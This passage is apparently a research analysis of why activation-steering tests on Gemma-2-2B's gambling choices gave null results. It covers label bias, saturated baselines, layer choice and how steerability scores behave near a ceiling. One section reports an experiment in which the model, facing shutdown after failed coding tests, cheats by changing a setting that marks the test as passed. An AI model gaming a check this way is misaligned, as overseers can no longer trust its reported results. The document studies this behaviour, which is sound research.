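The gamble is option A in the sample prompt for the steering test. Zhu and colleagues randomised the order of the options when they measured the model's preferences, but don't mention doing so for this test. If the gamble was always option A, label bias could explain the whole result. A model that answers "A" whatever the options are would seem to gamble 100% of the time, and steering it with a vector for risk appetite would have little effect because its answer would not depend on risk.

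This is only a possibility, because the researchers may have balanced the letters without saying so, and a model that always answered "A" would then have scored 50%. The larger model had room to move in both directions with the same kind of prompt, so the prompt format does not force every Gemma model to answer "A".

Label bias would have to add at least 5.3 to the log-odds to produce a reported 100% by itself. In the most comparable measurement, Buchanan and Foster estimate that Gemma-2-9B's bias towards option A, which always came first, added only about 0.7 to the log-odds in their main set of portfolio choices. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), an evaluation of the newer Gemma 4, reports a bias towards the first position that added between 0.17 and 0.88 to the log-odds in eight test conditions.

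Much stronger biases appear when the content gives a model no reason to prefer either option. Buchanan and Foster also offered each model two identical portfolios and scored how evenly it split its probability between the letters, from 0 for everything on one letter to 1 for an even split. The score is 2/(1 + e^|L|), where L is the log-odds of one letter over the other, so the average score sets a minimum for the average size of L. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.80, which implies log-odds of at least 0.4, but with slightly different wording its score fell to 0.17, which implies at least 2.4. Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-31B scored close enough to zero to imply log-odds above 7.5 and 10 respectively. A label bias of that size would give one letter a probability of at least 99.9%.

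The same experiments show that the content of the options can outweigh their position. Buchanan and Foster presented each pair of portfolios in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of cases when return and risk had to be traded off, and in 42% when the portfolios were equally attractive. The four test gambles are close in expected value, so they resemble the pairs on which position mattered most.

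Results from other models do not settle which way Gemma-2-2B would lean:

- *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) found no consistent pattern of bias among models of different sizes in the same family, so the 9B model's modest bias says little about the 2B model's.
- *RBCorr* (2026) found that larger models usually spread their answers more evenly than smaller ones, and that models trained to follow instructions do so more than models without that training. Gemma-2-2B is small, but the version in the gambling experiment had instruction training.
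- *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters favoured "A", that small Llama 3.2 models avoided it, and that Gemma 3 models were more balanced.
- *Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) recorded an almost total bias in Llama-2-7B. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, it chose "A" 0.05% of the time, although "A" was correct for 25% of the questions.

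Reading a model's answer from its first token can exaggerate label bias. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that Gemma-7B, from the generation before Gemma 2, had the most biased first-token answers of the models tested. Its written answers were less biased and differed from its first-token answers 56.8% of the time.

Unlike "B", "A" is also an English word. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found that small models favoured the label "A" and suggested that this is because the word often begins a sentence. When the labels included both "A" and "I", they favoured "I" instead. In the gambling test, the prompt did not ask for a letter alone, so some of the probability on "A" could belong to replies that begin with the article, such as "A rational person would...". The normalised choice probability would count these as choosing the gamble. If the model gave little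 probability to either letter as an answer, even a small probability of such replies could make "A" hundreds of times as likely as "B".

### Vectors that carry little about the choice

Negative steering would also have failed if the vectors had little to do with how Gemma-2-2B chooses. Label bias could also have produced such vectors. The MCMC vector depends on the model's choices between pairs of gambles shown in random order. If the model had always answered "A", it would have kept or replaced the current gamble at random. The resulting map of its preferences would have reflected chance, and a regression on it would have found activations that correlate with noise.

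The elicitation prompt differed from the test prompt, though, and asked for only "A" or "B", so the model's choices may have depended on the gambles under one prompt but not the other. Label bias could not have spoiled the word-list vector or the certainty-equivalent vector in this way, because the first did not depend on the model's choices and the second came from dollar amounts.

The shift in the model's risk ratings suggests that the vectors contained some information, but a strong steering vector can change a model's answers even if it doesn't represent the intended concept. In *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Cho, Wu and Koshiyama steered Gemma-2-2B with features extracted from its activations by a sparse autoencoder. Steering with randomly chosen features lowered its accuracy on ambiguous questions about social bias from 60.2% to 58.4%, and raised its score on a test of resistance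 to harmful requests from 41.5% to 45.4%. The changes are small, and the second is well within the variation between runs, but they are a reason to compare any steering vector with a random one of the same length.

### An unsuitable layer

A vector may also work well at one layer and not at another. The best layer in Gemma-2-2B varies widely with the task. Cho and colleagues used layer 5 for questions about social bias, layer 20 for mathematics and layer 24 for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses layer 20 in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to match earlier work, although that is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% through the larger one. A layer chosen by convention, or because it suited the risk ratings, could easily be wrong for the gambles.

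For the larger model, Zhu and colleagues chose the layer with the highest steerability. That method fails when the baseline is near 100%, because the score is almost the same at every layer. Suppose that the baseline log-odds are 10 and that negative steering lowers them by 3 at one layer and by nothing at another. If positive steering adds almost nothing to the probability, the two layers score about 0.0009 and 0. Many researchers run these models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which any probability above about 99.8% rounds to exactly 1. If the final probabilities were in that format, both layers would score zero and the choice between them would be arbitrary.

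The appendix does not give a layer for the 2B model's choices. An unsuitable layer could explain the null result if the researchers tested only one or a few layers. If they tested all 26 and the score was near zero at every layer, the cause must lie in the baseline, the vectors or the measurement.

### Whether a push of 900 should have overridden the baseline

In the limit of very large multipliers, the choice depends only on which letter the vector favours, whatever the baseline. If the log-odds there are ℓ for positive multipliers and −ℓ for negative ones, and the gamble is always option A, then

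steerability = tanh(ℓ/2)

This is close to zero only if the vector is almost exactly neutral between the letters. Even log-odds of 0.5 would give a steerability of 0.24, or −0.24 if the vector favoured "B". A steerability near zero for all three vectors therefore suggests that ±900 did not reach the limit, unless the gamble was option A half the time and option B the other half, in which case the two effects would cancel.

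Whether 900 is a large push depends on the length of the activations at the chosen layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore expresses the push as a fraction of the activation's length, from 0 to 1. Cho and colleagues note that activations in Gemma-2-2B grow longer in later layers, so the same push has a weaker effect there.

Some evidence suggests that a multiplier of 900 is not unusual for a Gemma model. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) used multipliers of 200 to 1,200 on vectors of length one to steer a Gemma model's writing. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that function vectors, which make a model perform a particular task, had an average length of about 280 in the 42-layer Gemma 2 model. Zhu and colleagues also print sentences that Gemma-2-9B wrote with a multiplier of 900 applied at its final layer.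 The sentences are fluent and on topic, such as remarks about the open road in reply to a prompt about motorcycles, so the prompt clearly still influenced the output.

The same push is probably much stronger in the middle of the smaller model. *Steering Denoiser*, a student project on Hugging Face, trained a network to repair artificially corrupted activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Its published figures imply a mean squared error of about 36 for the corruption. If that is an average over the activation's 2,304 entries, and the corruption ranged evenly from zero to three times the typical activation length, the typical length was about 165. A push of 900 would be more than five times as long. Both assumptions may be wrong, so this gives only the order of magnitude.

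The length also varies within a prompt. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found that Gemma-2-2B produces a few extremely large activation values only when the input includes the special token that marks the beginning of a text. A steering vector that overwhelms the activations at ordinary words could be small compared with the activation at that token.

A push well short of the limit can still lower the baseline. Suppose a researcher adds a vector to the residual stream just before the model's final rescaling. If the vector is at right angles to the activation and r times as long, rescaling divides the original log-odds by √(1 + r²), even when the vector is neutral between the two letters. The table gives the resulting probabilities, ignoring Gemma 2's compression of large logits.

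| Length of push relative to activation | Share of log-odds that remains | Probability from baseline log-odds of 5.3 | Probability from baseline log-odds of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 32% | 84% | 96% |
| 5 | 20% | 74% | 88% |

The probability of choosing the gamble falls by the same amount whether the multiplier is positive or negative. Steerability is the difference between the probabilities in these two conditions, so it remains zero. A negligible score therefore doesn't establish that the model kept choosing the gamble with a probability of 100%, because the probability could have dropped to 84% in both conditions.

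### A collapse that the choice probability hides

Strong steering can also stop the model from giving a usable answer, and normalising over "A" and "B" hides this. Suppose "A" is the gamble, and steering cuts the probability of "A" from 0.4 to 0.00004 and that of "B" from 0.0004 to 0.00000004. The choice probability of the gamble is 99.9% both before and after, even though the model has stopped answering the question.

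Even without steering, Gemma-2-2B does not always answer with one of the option letters. Cho and colleagues found that its accuracy on MMLU rose from 51.5% to 55.2% when they allowed it to output only the four letters. Strong steering makes its output much worse. In *Steering Denoiser*, another language model scored the steered text for coherence from 0 to 100. The average was 57 when the steering vector was half the typical activation length and 22 when it was equal to that length. At the higher strength, the model also assigned the text a much lower probability, with a perplexity 25 times the unsteered level. The steering was meant to make the model sound evil, but the score for that trait was only 14 out of 100 at the lower strength and 13 at the higher.

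A 2026 blog post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, describes a similar failure with Gemma 3 models that were asked what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon. To build the steering vector, the author took the difference between the activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara. The author then measured how often the model's answer contained "owl" at different steering strengths, and gave the steered models five simple programming problems to track general damage.

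Steering could make the smaller models answer "owl" while they still solved some of the problems. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer, so no steering strength had the intended effect. The three smaller models showed the same pattern on two other questions, about a capital city and a planet, with less room to steer as size increased.

The experiment is small, and its author regards it as a warning sign rather than firm evidence. It used the simplest available method, and the author suspects that a specific false fact is unusually hard to induce. One suggested reason is that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers.

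The trend with size is the opposite of the one in the gambling experiment, where steering changed the larger model's choices but not the smaller one's, so the robustness of large models can't explain why Gemma-2-2B didn't respond. The finding that does apply to the gambling experiment is that a strong preference can outlast a model's ability to write sensibly. The breakdown was obvious in the caracara test because it included written answers and programming scores. If it had measured only the relative probabilities of "owl" and "falcon", the same models might have looked stable.

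### Observations that would separate the explanations

Each explanation in the table predicts a different pattern across four measurements that a researcher could make on the same model and gambles.

| Explanation | Choice of gamble when it is option B, without steering | Log-odds of gamble at the tested layer | Log-odds at other layers | Combined probability of "A" and "B" under steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
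| Very high baseline | Stays near 100% | Fall clearly under negative steering, rise under positive | May also move | Roughly unchanged |
| Vector unrelated to the choice | Stays near 100% | Hardly move | Hardly move at any layer | Roughly unchanged |
| Unsuitable layer | Stays near 100% | Hardly move | Move as intended at some layer | Roughly unchanged |
| Label bias | Falls sharply | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |
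| Push too strong | Stays near 100% | Move towards zero under both signs, or become erratic | Depend on activation length | Collapses |

Swapping the letters shows whether label bias explains the failure, and it requires no steering. Measuring the log-odds at the tested layer distinguishes a very high baseline from an unrelated vector or an unsuitable layer, and scanning the other layers distinguishes the last two from each other. The combined probability of the letters shows whether the steering was too strong. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, but that the error levels off at very large multipliers, where the output no longer depends on the prompt. This provides another check for excessive steering. If the error of Gemma-2-2B had already levelled off at a multiplier of 900, its baseline preference could not have kept the choice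 from changing.

More than one explanation may be true. For example, if swapping the letters lowered the probability of the gamble from 100% to 60%, the model would have both a label bias and some preference for the gamble. Researchers would still need the steering test to find out whether the vectors could change that preference.

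## How ceilings distort steerability scores

Steerability has no standard formula. Zhu and colleagues subtract the probability of gambling under negative steering from the probability under positive steering. Other researchers fit a slope, divide the change by the largest change the baseline allows, or look for the smallest multiplier that has a chosen effect. These formulas usually rank two vectors in the same order if both are tested on the same model and its baseline is near 50%. When the baseline is near 100%, the same vector can look useless, strong or impossible to score, depending on the formula.

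The worked examples below use invented numbers, and they assume that each unit of the multiplier adds a fixed amount to the log-odds.

### Scores based on probabilities

The simplest score is p₁ − p₀, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of choosing the risky option before and after steering. Its maximum size is the headroom, the distance from p₀ to the limit of the scale in the direction of steering. With a baseline of 98%, upward steering therefore cannot score above 0.02. Saturation also keeps the score for downward steering small unless the shift in log-odds is large.

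Some researchers report the change as a percentage of the baseline, (p₁ − p₀)/p₀, which makes steering look even weaker when the baseline is high. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compares methods by their percentage gain over the unsteered score. Gains of several hundred percent were possible on its set of emotions. On another benchmark, where the unsteered score was between 60 and 68, gains ranged from 1% to 37%, and the paper notes that this compressed the differences between methods. If that scale ends at 100, a model that starts at 68 can gain at most 47%, so a perfect score would give a smaller percentage gain than a mediocre result on the emotions.

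An obvious correction is to divide by the headroom:

share of headroom used = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Dividing the rise by the largest rise possible gives a score of 0.5 both for a rise from 50% to 75% and for one from 98% to 99%, so upward effects no longer vanish near the ceiling. If steering multiplies the odds by k, the score approaches 1 − 1/k as the baseline approaches 100%. The score still depends on the baseline, and the same vector now looks stronger at a high baseline than at a low one. For example, a shift of 1 in the log-odds scores 0.15 from a baseline of 10%, 0.46 from 50% and 0.63 from 99%.

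The correction also needs very precise probabilities. Suppose a paper reports a baseline of 99.9% and a steered probability of 100.0%. The reported figures give a score of 1, but the exact values could be 99.949% and 99.951%, which would give a score of 0.04. If the reported baseline is 100%, as it was for Gemma-2-2B, the formula divides by zero.

For downward steering, the headroom is p₀, so the score becomes (p₀ − p₁)/p₀. When p₀ is close to 1, dividing by it barely changes the score. A vector that lowers the log-odds from 8 to 4 scores 0.018 with or without the correction. Dividing by headroom corrects for the limited room left on the scale, but not for saturation, where even a large drop in log-odds near the ceiling lowers the probability only slightly.

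This kind of correction can also matter a lot for probes, which are simple predictors that researchers train to read some quantity from a model's activations. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares a probe's score with what a few simple inputs already predict and with the best that the full input could predict. Garg calls the gap between these two reference points "headroom", which is different from the distance between a baseline and the end of a scale.

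In one experiment, Garg changed the data given to small transformers, and the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The best possible score also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the drop did not necessarily mean that the models had lost information. The probe captured about the same share of the gap before the change (0.78) and after it (0.82). Garg could calculate the best possible score exactly because the data came from a known formula. A steering researcher knows that a probability cannot exceed 1, but does not know how far a good vector should have moved it.

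### An index that allows for the baseline only in part

Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, tried to make models with different baselines comparable. They steered with prompts rather than activations. To make a model more conscientious, for example, they told it to follow principles such as keeping very organised and clean, then asked whether it would make various other statements. They used the yes-or-no answers to build a profile, which is a distribution over the probability that the model shows the trait.

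Their steering capacity is the distance between the model's unsteered profile and the profile it would have if it gave every answer in the target direction. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The index for upward steering is

index = [W(unsteered, top) − W(steered, top)] / W(top, bottom)

where W is the distance, and "top" and "bottom" are the profiles with every answer in the positive or the negative direction. The numerator is the part of the capacity that steering used up. Miehling and colleagues describe the index as the extent of steering relative to capacity, but the denominator is the length of the whole scale. If each profile is narrow enough to treat as a single probability, the distances are plain differences and the index reduces to p₁ − p₀.

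A model that starts near the end of a scale has little room to move, which caps its steerability index. Miehling and colleagues found that the unsteered answers of phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, lay almost entirely at one end of the openness scale. They say this limits how much further the model can be steered in that direction. If such a model started at 0.97 (an invented figure), its index could not exceed 0.03 even if steering made every answer open. A model that started at 0.50 and moved to 0.60 would score 0.10, despite using only a fifth of its room.

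The cap affects how to read the main results of Miehling and colleagues, who found that models were generally easier to steer downward than upward. With a single steering statement, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average index of 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward. The upward and downward capacities add up to 1 on this scale, so a downward index of 0.56 leaves an upward capacity of at most 0.44. If the average baseline were 0.72, steering would have covered about 78% of the available room in both directions, and the asymmetry would come entirely from the baseline. Miehling and colleagues distinguish an offset baseline from real resistance to steering where there is room, but their average scores combine the two.

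### The slope of the log-odds

A score based on log-odds avoids the flat parts of the probability curve. In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured a model's propensity for a behaviour as the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the answer that does not. With two answer letters, this difference is the log-odds. They averaged it over a dataset at each of seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the averages, and defined steerability as the slope.

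Because the multipliers are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, the least-squares slope is simply

s = (1/7) × [the sum over the seven multipliers of c × m(c)]

where c is the multiplier and m(c) the mean logit difference. Suppose that m(c) = b + a × c, with baseline b. The baseline contributes b times the sum of the multipliers, which is zero, so the slope is a whatever the baseline. With a baseline of 10 and a = 2, the mean logit differences run from 7 to 13 and the slope is 2. The probability meanwhile stays between 99.9% and 99.9998%. With a baseline of 0, the slope is still 2, and the probability runs from 5% to 95%.

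Researchers still use this score. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) applied it to six models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, to see whether they could predict which vectors would work from how well the activations for opposite answers separate. A signal-to-noise ratio, the distance between the two groups of activations relative to the spread within them, correlated with the slope at 0.76. They note that instruction-tuned models may already favour some of the behaviours without steering. If they had scored differences in probability, the datasets with the highest baselines would have received low scores even where the activations separated clearly.

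The slope also has limits as a measure. Doubling the vector's length doubles the slope. In Gemma 2, which compresses large logits, an extreme baseline can still lower the slope somewhat. A vector can also have a high slope without changing any answers, as in the example with a baseline of 10.

The slope does not depend on the baseline, which can also be a drawback. Tan and colleagues tested whether steering vectors keep working when the instructions in the prompt change. Pinto objects that the new instructions named the trait itself, so they also moved the baseline, and that shifting a locally straight curve sideways does not change its slope. A researcher who looks only at the slope could miss that a much smaller multiplier produces the same behaviour in the new context.

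### The multiplier needed for a set effect

One can also fix the effect and measure how hard one has to push. If the target is a set probability, the multiplier needed is

c* = (target log-odds − baseline log-odds) / a

where a is again the shift per unit of the multiplier. A lower value means easier steering. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, use a rule of this form to set the strength of steering, although their target is the probability that a probe assigns to a concept, not the probability of an answer. The rule gives a strength of zero if the activation already meets the target. Their targets were extreme, 99.99% towards a concept and 0.01% away from it. Even so, depending on the dataset and direction, between 17% and 46% of the combinations of layer and prompt needed no steering.

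Scoring steerability by the multiplier needed to reach a target choice probability makes a saturated model look either very easy or very hard to steer. If the target is at least a 90% probability of gambling and the baseline is 99%, every vector needs a multiplier of zero, including a random one. If the target is 50%, the result depends on the baseline as much as on the vector. A vector that shifts the log-odds by 1 per unit needs a multiplier of −3 from a baseline log-odds of 3, and a vector four times as strong needs the same multiplier from a baseline of 12.

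A steerability score can instead be the smallest steering strength that produces a fixed change in behavior. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered with sparse autoencoder features and recorded the smallest multiplier that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by at least 10 percentage points. That increase is impossible from a baseline above 90%, and below 90% the multiplier needed depends heavily on the baseline. Going from 50% to 60% takes a shift of 0.41 in the log-odds, while going from 89% to 99% takes 2.5, so the same feature would need a multiplier about six times as large.

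Some features in this experiment never reached the threshold at any multiplier up to the maximum of 20. Khan and colleagues treat them as right-censored, the statistical term for values known only to exceed some limit. In Gemma-2-2B, these were 12% of features at layer 20 and 27% at layer 22. In Gemma-2-9B, they were 3% at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36. A ceiling cannot explain the difference between two layers of one model, because both layers start from the same unsteered refusal rate. It could contribute to the difference between the two models, which may refuse at different rates before steering.

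Censored cases also distort averages if researchers leave them out. Among the features that reached the threshold in the 9B model, the mean multiplier was 4.25 at layer 20 and 4.83 at layer 36. The similarity between these means is misleading because the second omits almost half the features at layer 36. Khan and colleagues therefore report the censoring rates and keep the censored features in their rank correlations. But a censored feature normally counts as hard to steer, which is wrong when the baseline leaves less than 10 points of room.

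The threshold can be difficult to locate. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) defines it as the strength at which a judge model gives the steered replies an average score of 30 out of 100. Individual replies tended to be either mostly on topic or completely derailed, so the average was noisy and each feature's threshold is only approximate.

The next table shows the scores for one invented vector that shifts the log-odds by 2 per unit of the multiplier. The first five rows use multipliers of +1 and −1.

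| Score | Baseline log-odds 0 (50%) | Baseline log-odds 8 (99.97%) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under positive minus negative steering | 0.76 | 0.002 |
| Percentage increase over baseline, upward | 76% | 0.03% |
| Share of headroom used, upward | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Share of headroom used, downward | 0.76 | 0.002 |
| Index of Miehling and colleagues, upward | 0.38 | 0.0003 |
| Slope of the log-odds | 2 | 2 |
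| Multiplier needed to reach 90% | 1.1 | 0 |
| Multiplier needed for a rise of 10 points | 0.2 | None is enough |
| Multiplier needed for a fall of 10 points | −0.2 | −2.9 |

### Rankings, averages and comparisons between models

A saturated baseline can reverse the ranking of two vectors. Suppose one vector shifts the log-odds by 4 in either direction from a baseline of 8. The probability of gambling is 99.999% under positive steering and 98.2% under negative steering, a difference of 0.018. A second vector shifts the log-odds by only 1 from a baseline of 0. Its probabilities are 73% and 27%, a difference of 0.46, so the weaker vector scores about 26 times as high.

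This reversal can happen only when the baselines differ. If both vectors act on the same gamble in the same model, the larger symmetric shift always gives the larger difference, even if both differences are tiny. The reversal is therefore a risk when researchers compare results across gambles, models or studies. Tan and colleagues note that the normalised probability always rises with the logit difference, so the two measures rank propensities in the same order. However, steerability is a change in propensity, and the two measures can rank changes differently.

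Averaging across gambles can also hide saturation. Suppose a vector shifts the log-odds of the risky option by 2 in either direction on each of four gambles. If all four baselines are 50%, the probability of choosing the risky option differs by 0.76 between the two directions on every gamble, so the average difference is 0.76. If two of the baselines are instead at log-odds of 12, those gambles contribute almost nothing and the average falls to 0.38, although the vector has the same effect on the log-odds of all four. With all baselines at 50%, a vector would also score 0.38 if it shifted only two of the gambles by 2, or all four by 0.8. The average therefore doesn't show whether a vector is weak on every gamble, works on only half of them, or works on all of them but was tested on some that were saturated.

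The same arithmetic can create a difference between two models. In this example, the vector shifts both models' log-odds by 2 in either direction.

| Model | Negative steering | Baseline | Positive steering | Difference in probability | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 11.9% | 50% | 88.1% | 0.76 | 4 |
| Y | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% | 0.12 | 4 |

Model X looks more than six times as steerable as model Y on the probability scale, but they are equally steerable on the log-odds scale. In statistical terms, model and steering interact (the effect of one depends on the other) on the probability scale but not on the log-odds scale.

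The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus described this problem in 1978 in *On Interpretation of Interactions*, a paper about memory experiments. Researchers usually measure something observable, such as the proportion of words recalled, to learn about something they cannot observe, such as the strength of a memory. Often they know only that one rises with the other. Loftus argued that they then cannot draw conclusions about the underlying quantity from many interactions, because switching to another scale that keeps the scores in the same order would make those interactions disappear.

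Some comparisons hold under any such change of scale. If steering moves one model from 12% to 88% and another from 60% to 80%, the first effect is larger on every scale that preserves order, because its range contains the other. But the ranges of models X and Y barely touch, so stretching the top of the scale enlarges one effect without enlarging the other.

Loftus's argument applies to log-odds as much as to probabilities. Equal shifts in log-odds mean equal steerability only if steering adds to the log-odds, and the evidence for that is weaker near the ceiling than in the middle of the range. Raw slopes are also hard to compare because the range of usable multipliers differs between behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) therefore uses the total change in score over the range that each behaviour tolerates. Those ranges also vary substantially between models,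 so the paper compares effect sizes only within a single model.

### Similar changes in points, different changes in log-odds

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B, which measured cheating rather than gambling, shows how much the choice of scale can matter even far from the ceiling. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which the model has failed a coding test seven times and faces shutdown if it fails again. It can cheat by changing a setting that marks the test as passed. Without steering, it cheated in 26% of replies. Steering towards calm and confidence raised the rate to 44%, and steering the other way by the same amount lowered it to 4%.

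The two effects are similar in percentage points, at 18 up and 22 down. In log-odds, the rise is 0.8 and the fall is 2.1, more than twice as large. A fall of 0.8 would have lowered the rate only to about 14%. A researcher using probabilities would conclude that the vector works about equally well in both directions, while one using log-odds would conclude that it suppresses cheating much better than it encourages it.

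The numbers are too uncertain to settle which is right, because each rate comes from 50 replies and two judge models agreed only moderately on what counted as cheating. LessWrong's automated filter also rejected the post under its policy on text written with language models. In a second scenario, steering in either direction lowered the cheating rate, from 46% to 8% with a positive multiplier and to 0% with a negative one. The two steered rates differ by only 8 points, although they are 38 and 46 points below the baseline. Still, the results are some evidence that Gemma-2-2B can respond strongly to steering when the baseline leaves room for the rate to change.

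### The case against log-odds

Log-odds can give a large score to a change that barely affects the model's choices. Suppose steering lowers the probability of gambling from 99.99% to 99.9%. The log-odds fall by 2.3, the same shift that would take a model from 50% to 9%. But in 1,000 choices, the first model would take the sure option about one more time than before, while the second would take it about 400 more times. The difference in probability is the better guide for someone who wants a more cautious assistant. It gives a score of nearly zero, which is correct because the vector did not make the model cautious.

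How much a small change in probability matters depends on what the model is used for. If the rare answer is a harmful action, a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 means that a system making a million decisions would take 1,000 harmful actions instead of 100. The same rise matters far less in a gamble of a few dollars. Log-odds are more useful for finding out whether a vector affects the choice at all, which the null result in Gemma-2-2B doesn't settle.

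Log-odds also magnify errors in small probabilities. The 4% cheating rate is 2 replies out of 50, and one fewer cheating reply would have lowered the log-odds by 0.7. At 44%, one reply more or less changes them by only 0.08. The 0% rate in the second scenario has no finite log-odds, so a researcher would have to leave it out or add an arbitrary correction.

Reading the logits directly removes this sampling noise, but log-odds are still sensitive to tiny changes when a probability is close to zero. If "B" has a probability of 0.00001, an unrelated change, such as different punctuation, can add another 0.00001, which doubles the probability and raises the log-odds by 0.7. Adding 0.00001 to a probability of 50% would barely change the log-odds. A shift in log-odds at an extreme baseline may therefore have little to do with risk, even when it is measured exactly.

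### How often current models choose near-deterministically

These distortions matter more if saturated baselines are common, and studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they are, at least when one option is clearly better. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) gave five models the Cambridge Gambling Task, in which a player guesses which of two colours of box hides a coin and bets on the guess. The models almost always chose the more common colour, even when its majority was slight. Two of them also placed bets of around 90%, which left little room for bet size to show an increase in risk-taking either.

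In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with even odds. Five of the models took the gamble in 94.3% to 99.9% of trials when it had the higher expected value, and in 0.2% to 10.0% when it had the lower. These are averages over many different gambles, so a model at 94.3% could have a fairly strong preference on every gamble, or be certain on most and unsure on a few. A model at 99.9% must be nearly certain on almost all of them.

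When the two options had the same expected value, most models took the gamble in only 11% to 38% of trials, closer to the floor than the ceiling. Gemma-2-2B was at the ceiling because it always gambled on such pairs. The older GPT-4o-mini took the gamble about half the time even when it was the worse option, and Llama 4 Maverick rarely took it at all.

Saturation also limited what Marks and Vollberg could measure in a second task, in which two of the models decided whether to buy a stock before a news event. In most conditions, the models chose the option with the higher expected value at least 99% of the time. Such uniform choices provide little evidence of how much a model minds losses compared with gains. Marks and Vollberg therefore interpreted their estimates of loss aversion only where choices varied enough, which was the case in one of the six conditions.

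Repeating the same prompt gives more direct evidence about a single gamble. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) asked 20 models each question 10 times. They define decisiveness as the average of max(p, 1 − p), where p is the share of replies that choose a given option. This score is 0.5 for a model that picks at random and 1 for a model that always repeats its choice. All the leading models were rather decisive, and those trained in mathematical reasoning were generally the most decisive.

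Ge and colleagues also fitted a choice model with a parameter, capped at 1,000, for how reliably an agent picks the option it values more. GPT-5.1 reached 1,000 for gains and 802 for losses. GPT-4.1 had 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses, so its choices between losses looked random. They may not have been random on any one prompt. The order of the options strongly influenced models without reasoning training, so an average near 50% over both orders can come from firm choices on every prompt.

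The most recent study, *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), found the sharpest choices. In its basic gamble, models chose between a 50% chance of 20 game tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers asked each question 50 times and estimated the sure amount at which each model switches from the gamble to the safe option. The standard deviation of this switch point was 0.002 tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash, about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, and 0.31 for Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 was therefore the least steady of the four, although the paper's text calls it the most stable.

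Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer models are steadier because they more often choose the option with the higher expected value. The full-size GPT-5.6 had an average switch point of 9.49 tokens. A model that always gambled rather than take a sure 9 tokens, but always took a sure 10, would have a switch point of about 9.5. If GPT-5.6 behaves this way, its baseline is at either the floor or the ceiling for all eleven amounts in the test.

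## When a null result counts against steering

"Steering had no effect" can mean that the vector did not change the model's preference, changed it in a way the measure could not detect, or changed it too little to matter. If a model chooses the gamble with 100% probability both before and after steering, any of these may be true, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
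| The vector did nothing | The log-odds of the risky option stay the same, within narrow limits |
| The vector did something the measure could not register | The log-odds move while the reported score does not |
| The vector did too little to matter | An upper limit on the size of the effect, and a reason, fixed in advance, for treating anything smaller as unimportant |

No measurement can show that an effect is exactly zero, so in practice "did nothing" means "did less than some stated amount". The null result in Gemma-2-2B was reported without log-odds or a stated amount, so it can't be used to distinguish between the three claims.

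### What 100 identical answers reveal

Researchers cannot always read token probabilities. A commercial model may not expose them, and a model that reasons at length before answering has no single token at which it decides. Researchers can instead sample many answers and count them, but this makes saturation harder to see.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and takes the gamble every time. If its true rate of safe choices is r, the chance of seeing no safe choices in n independent answers is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. So 100 risky answers out of 100 are compatible with a safe rate of up to about 3%. The log-odds of the risky choice could therefore be as low as about 3.5, or as high as 10 or 20.

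If steering lowers the log-odds of the risky choice from 10 to 4.6, its probability falls from 99.995% to 99%. A researcher who reads token probabilities sees this fall, but one who samples 100 answers has a 37% chance of seeing no safe choice. To show by sampling that the log-odds are above 5.3, a researcher needs about 600 answers, all of them risky. To show that they are above 10 takes about 66,000.

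The usual error bar does not show this. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) points out that the standard error of a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when all the answers agree, which wrongly suggests certainty. The paper recommends the Wilson score interval or a simple Bayesian interval, which both performed well in its small-sample simulations. For 100 risky answers out of 100, either gives a 95% interval from about 96% to 100%.

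These limits assume independent answers to the same question. If the 100 answers include 25 for each of four gambles, the safe rate on any one gamble could still be as high as about 11%, or log-odds of about 2 for the risky option.

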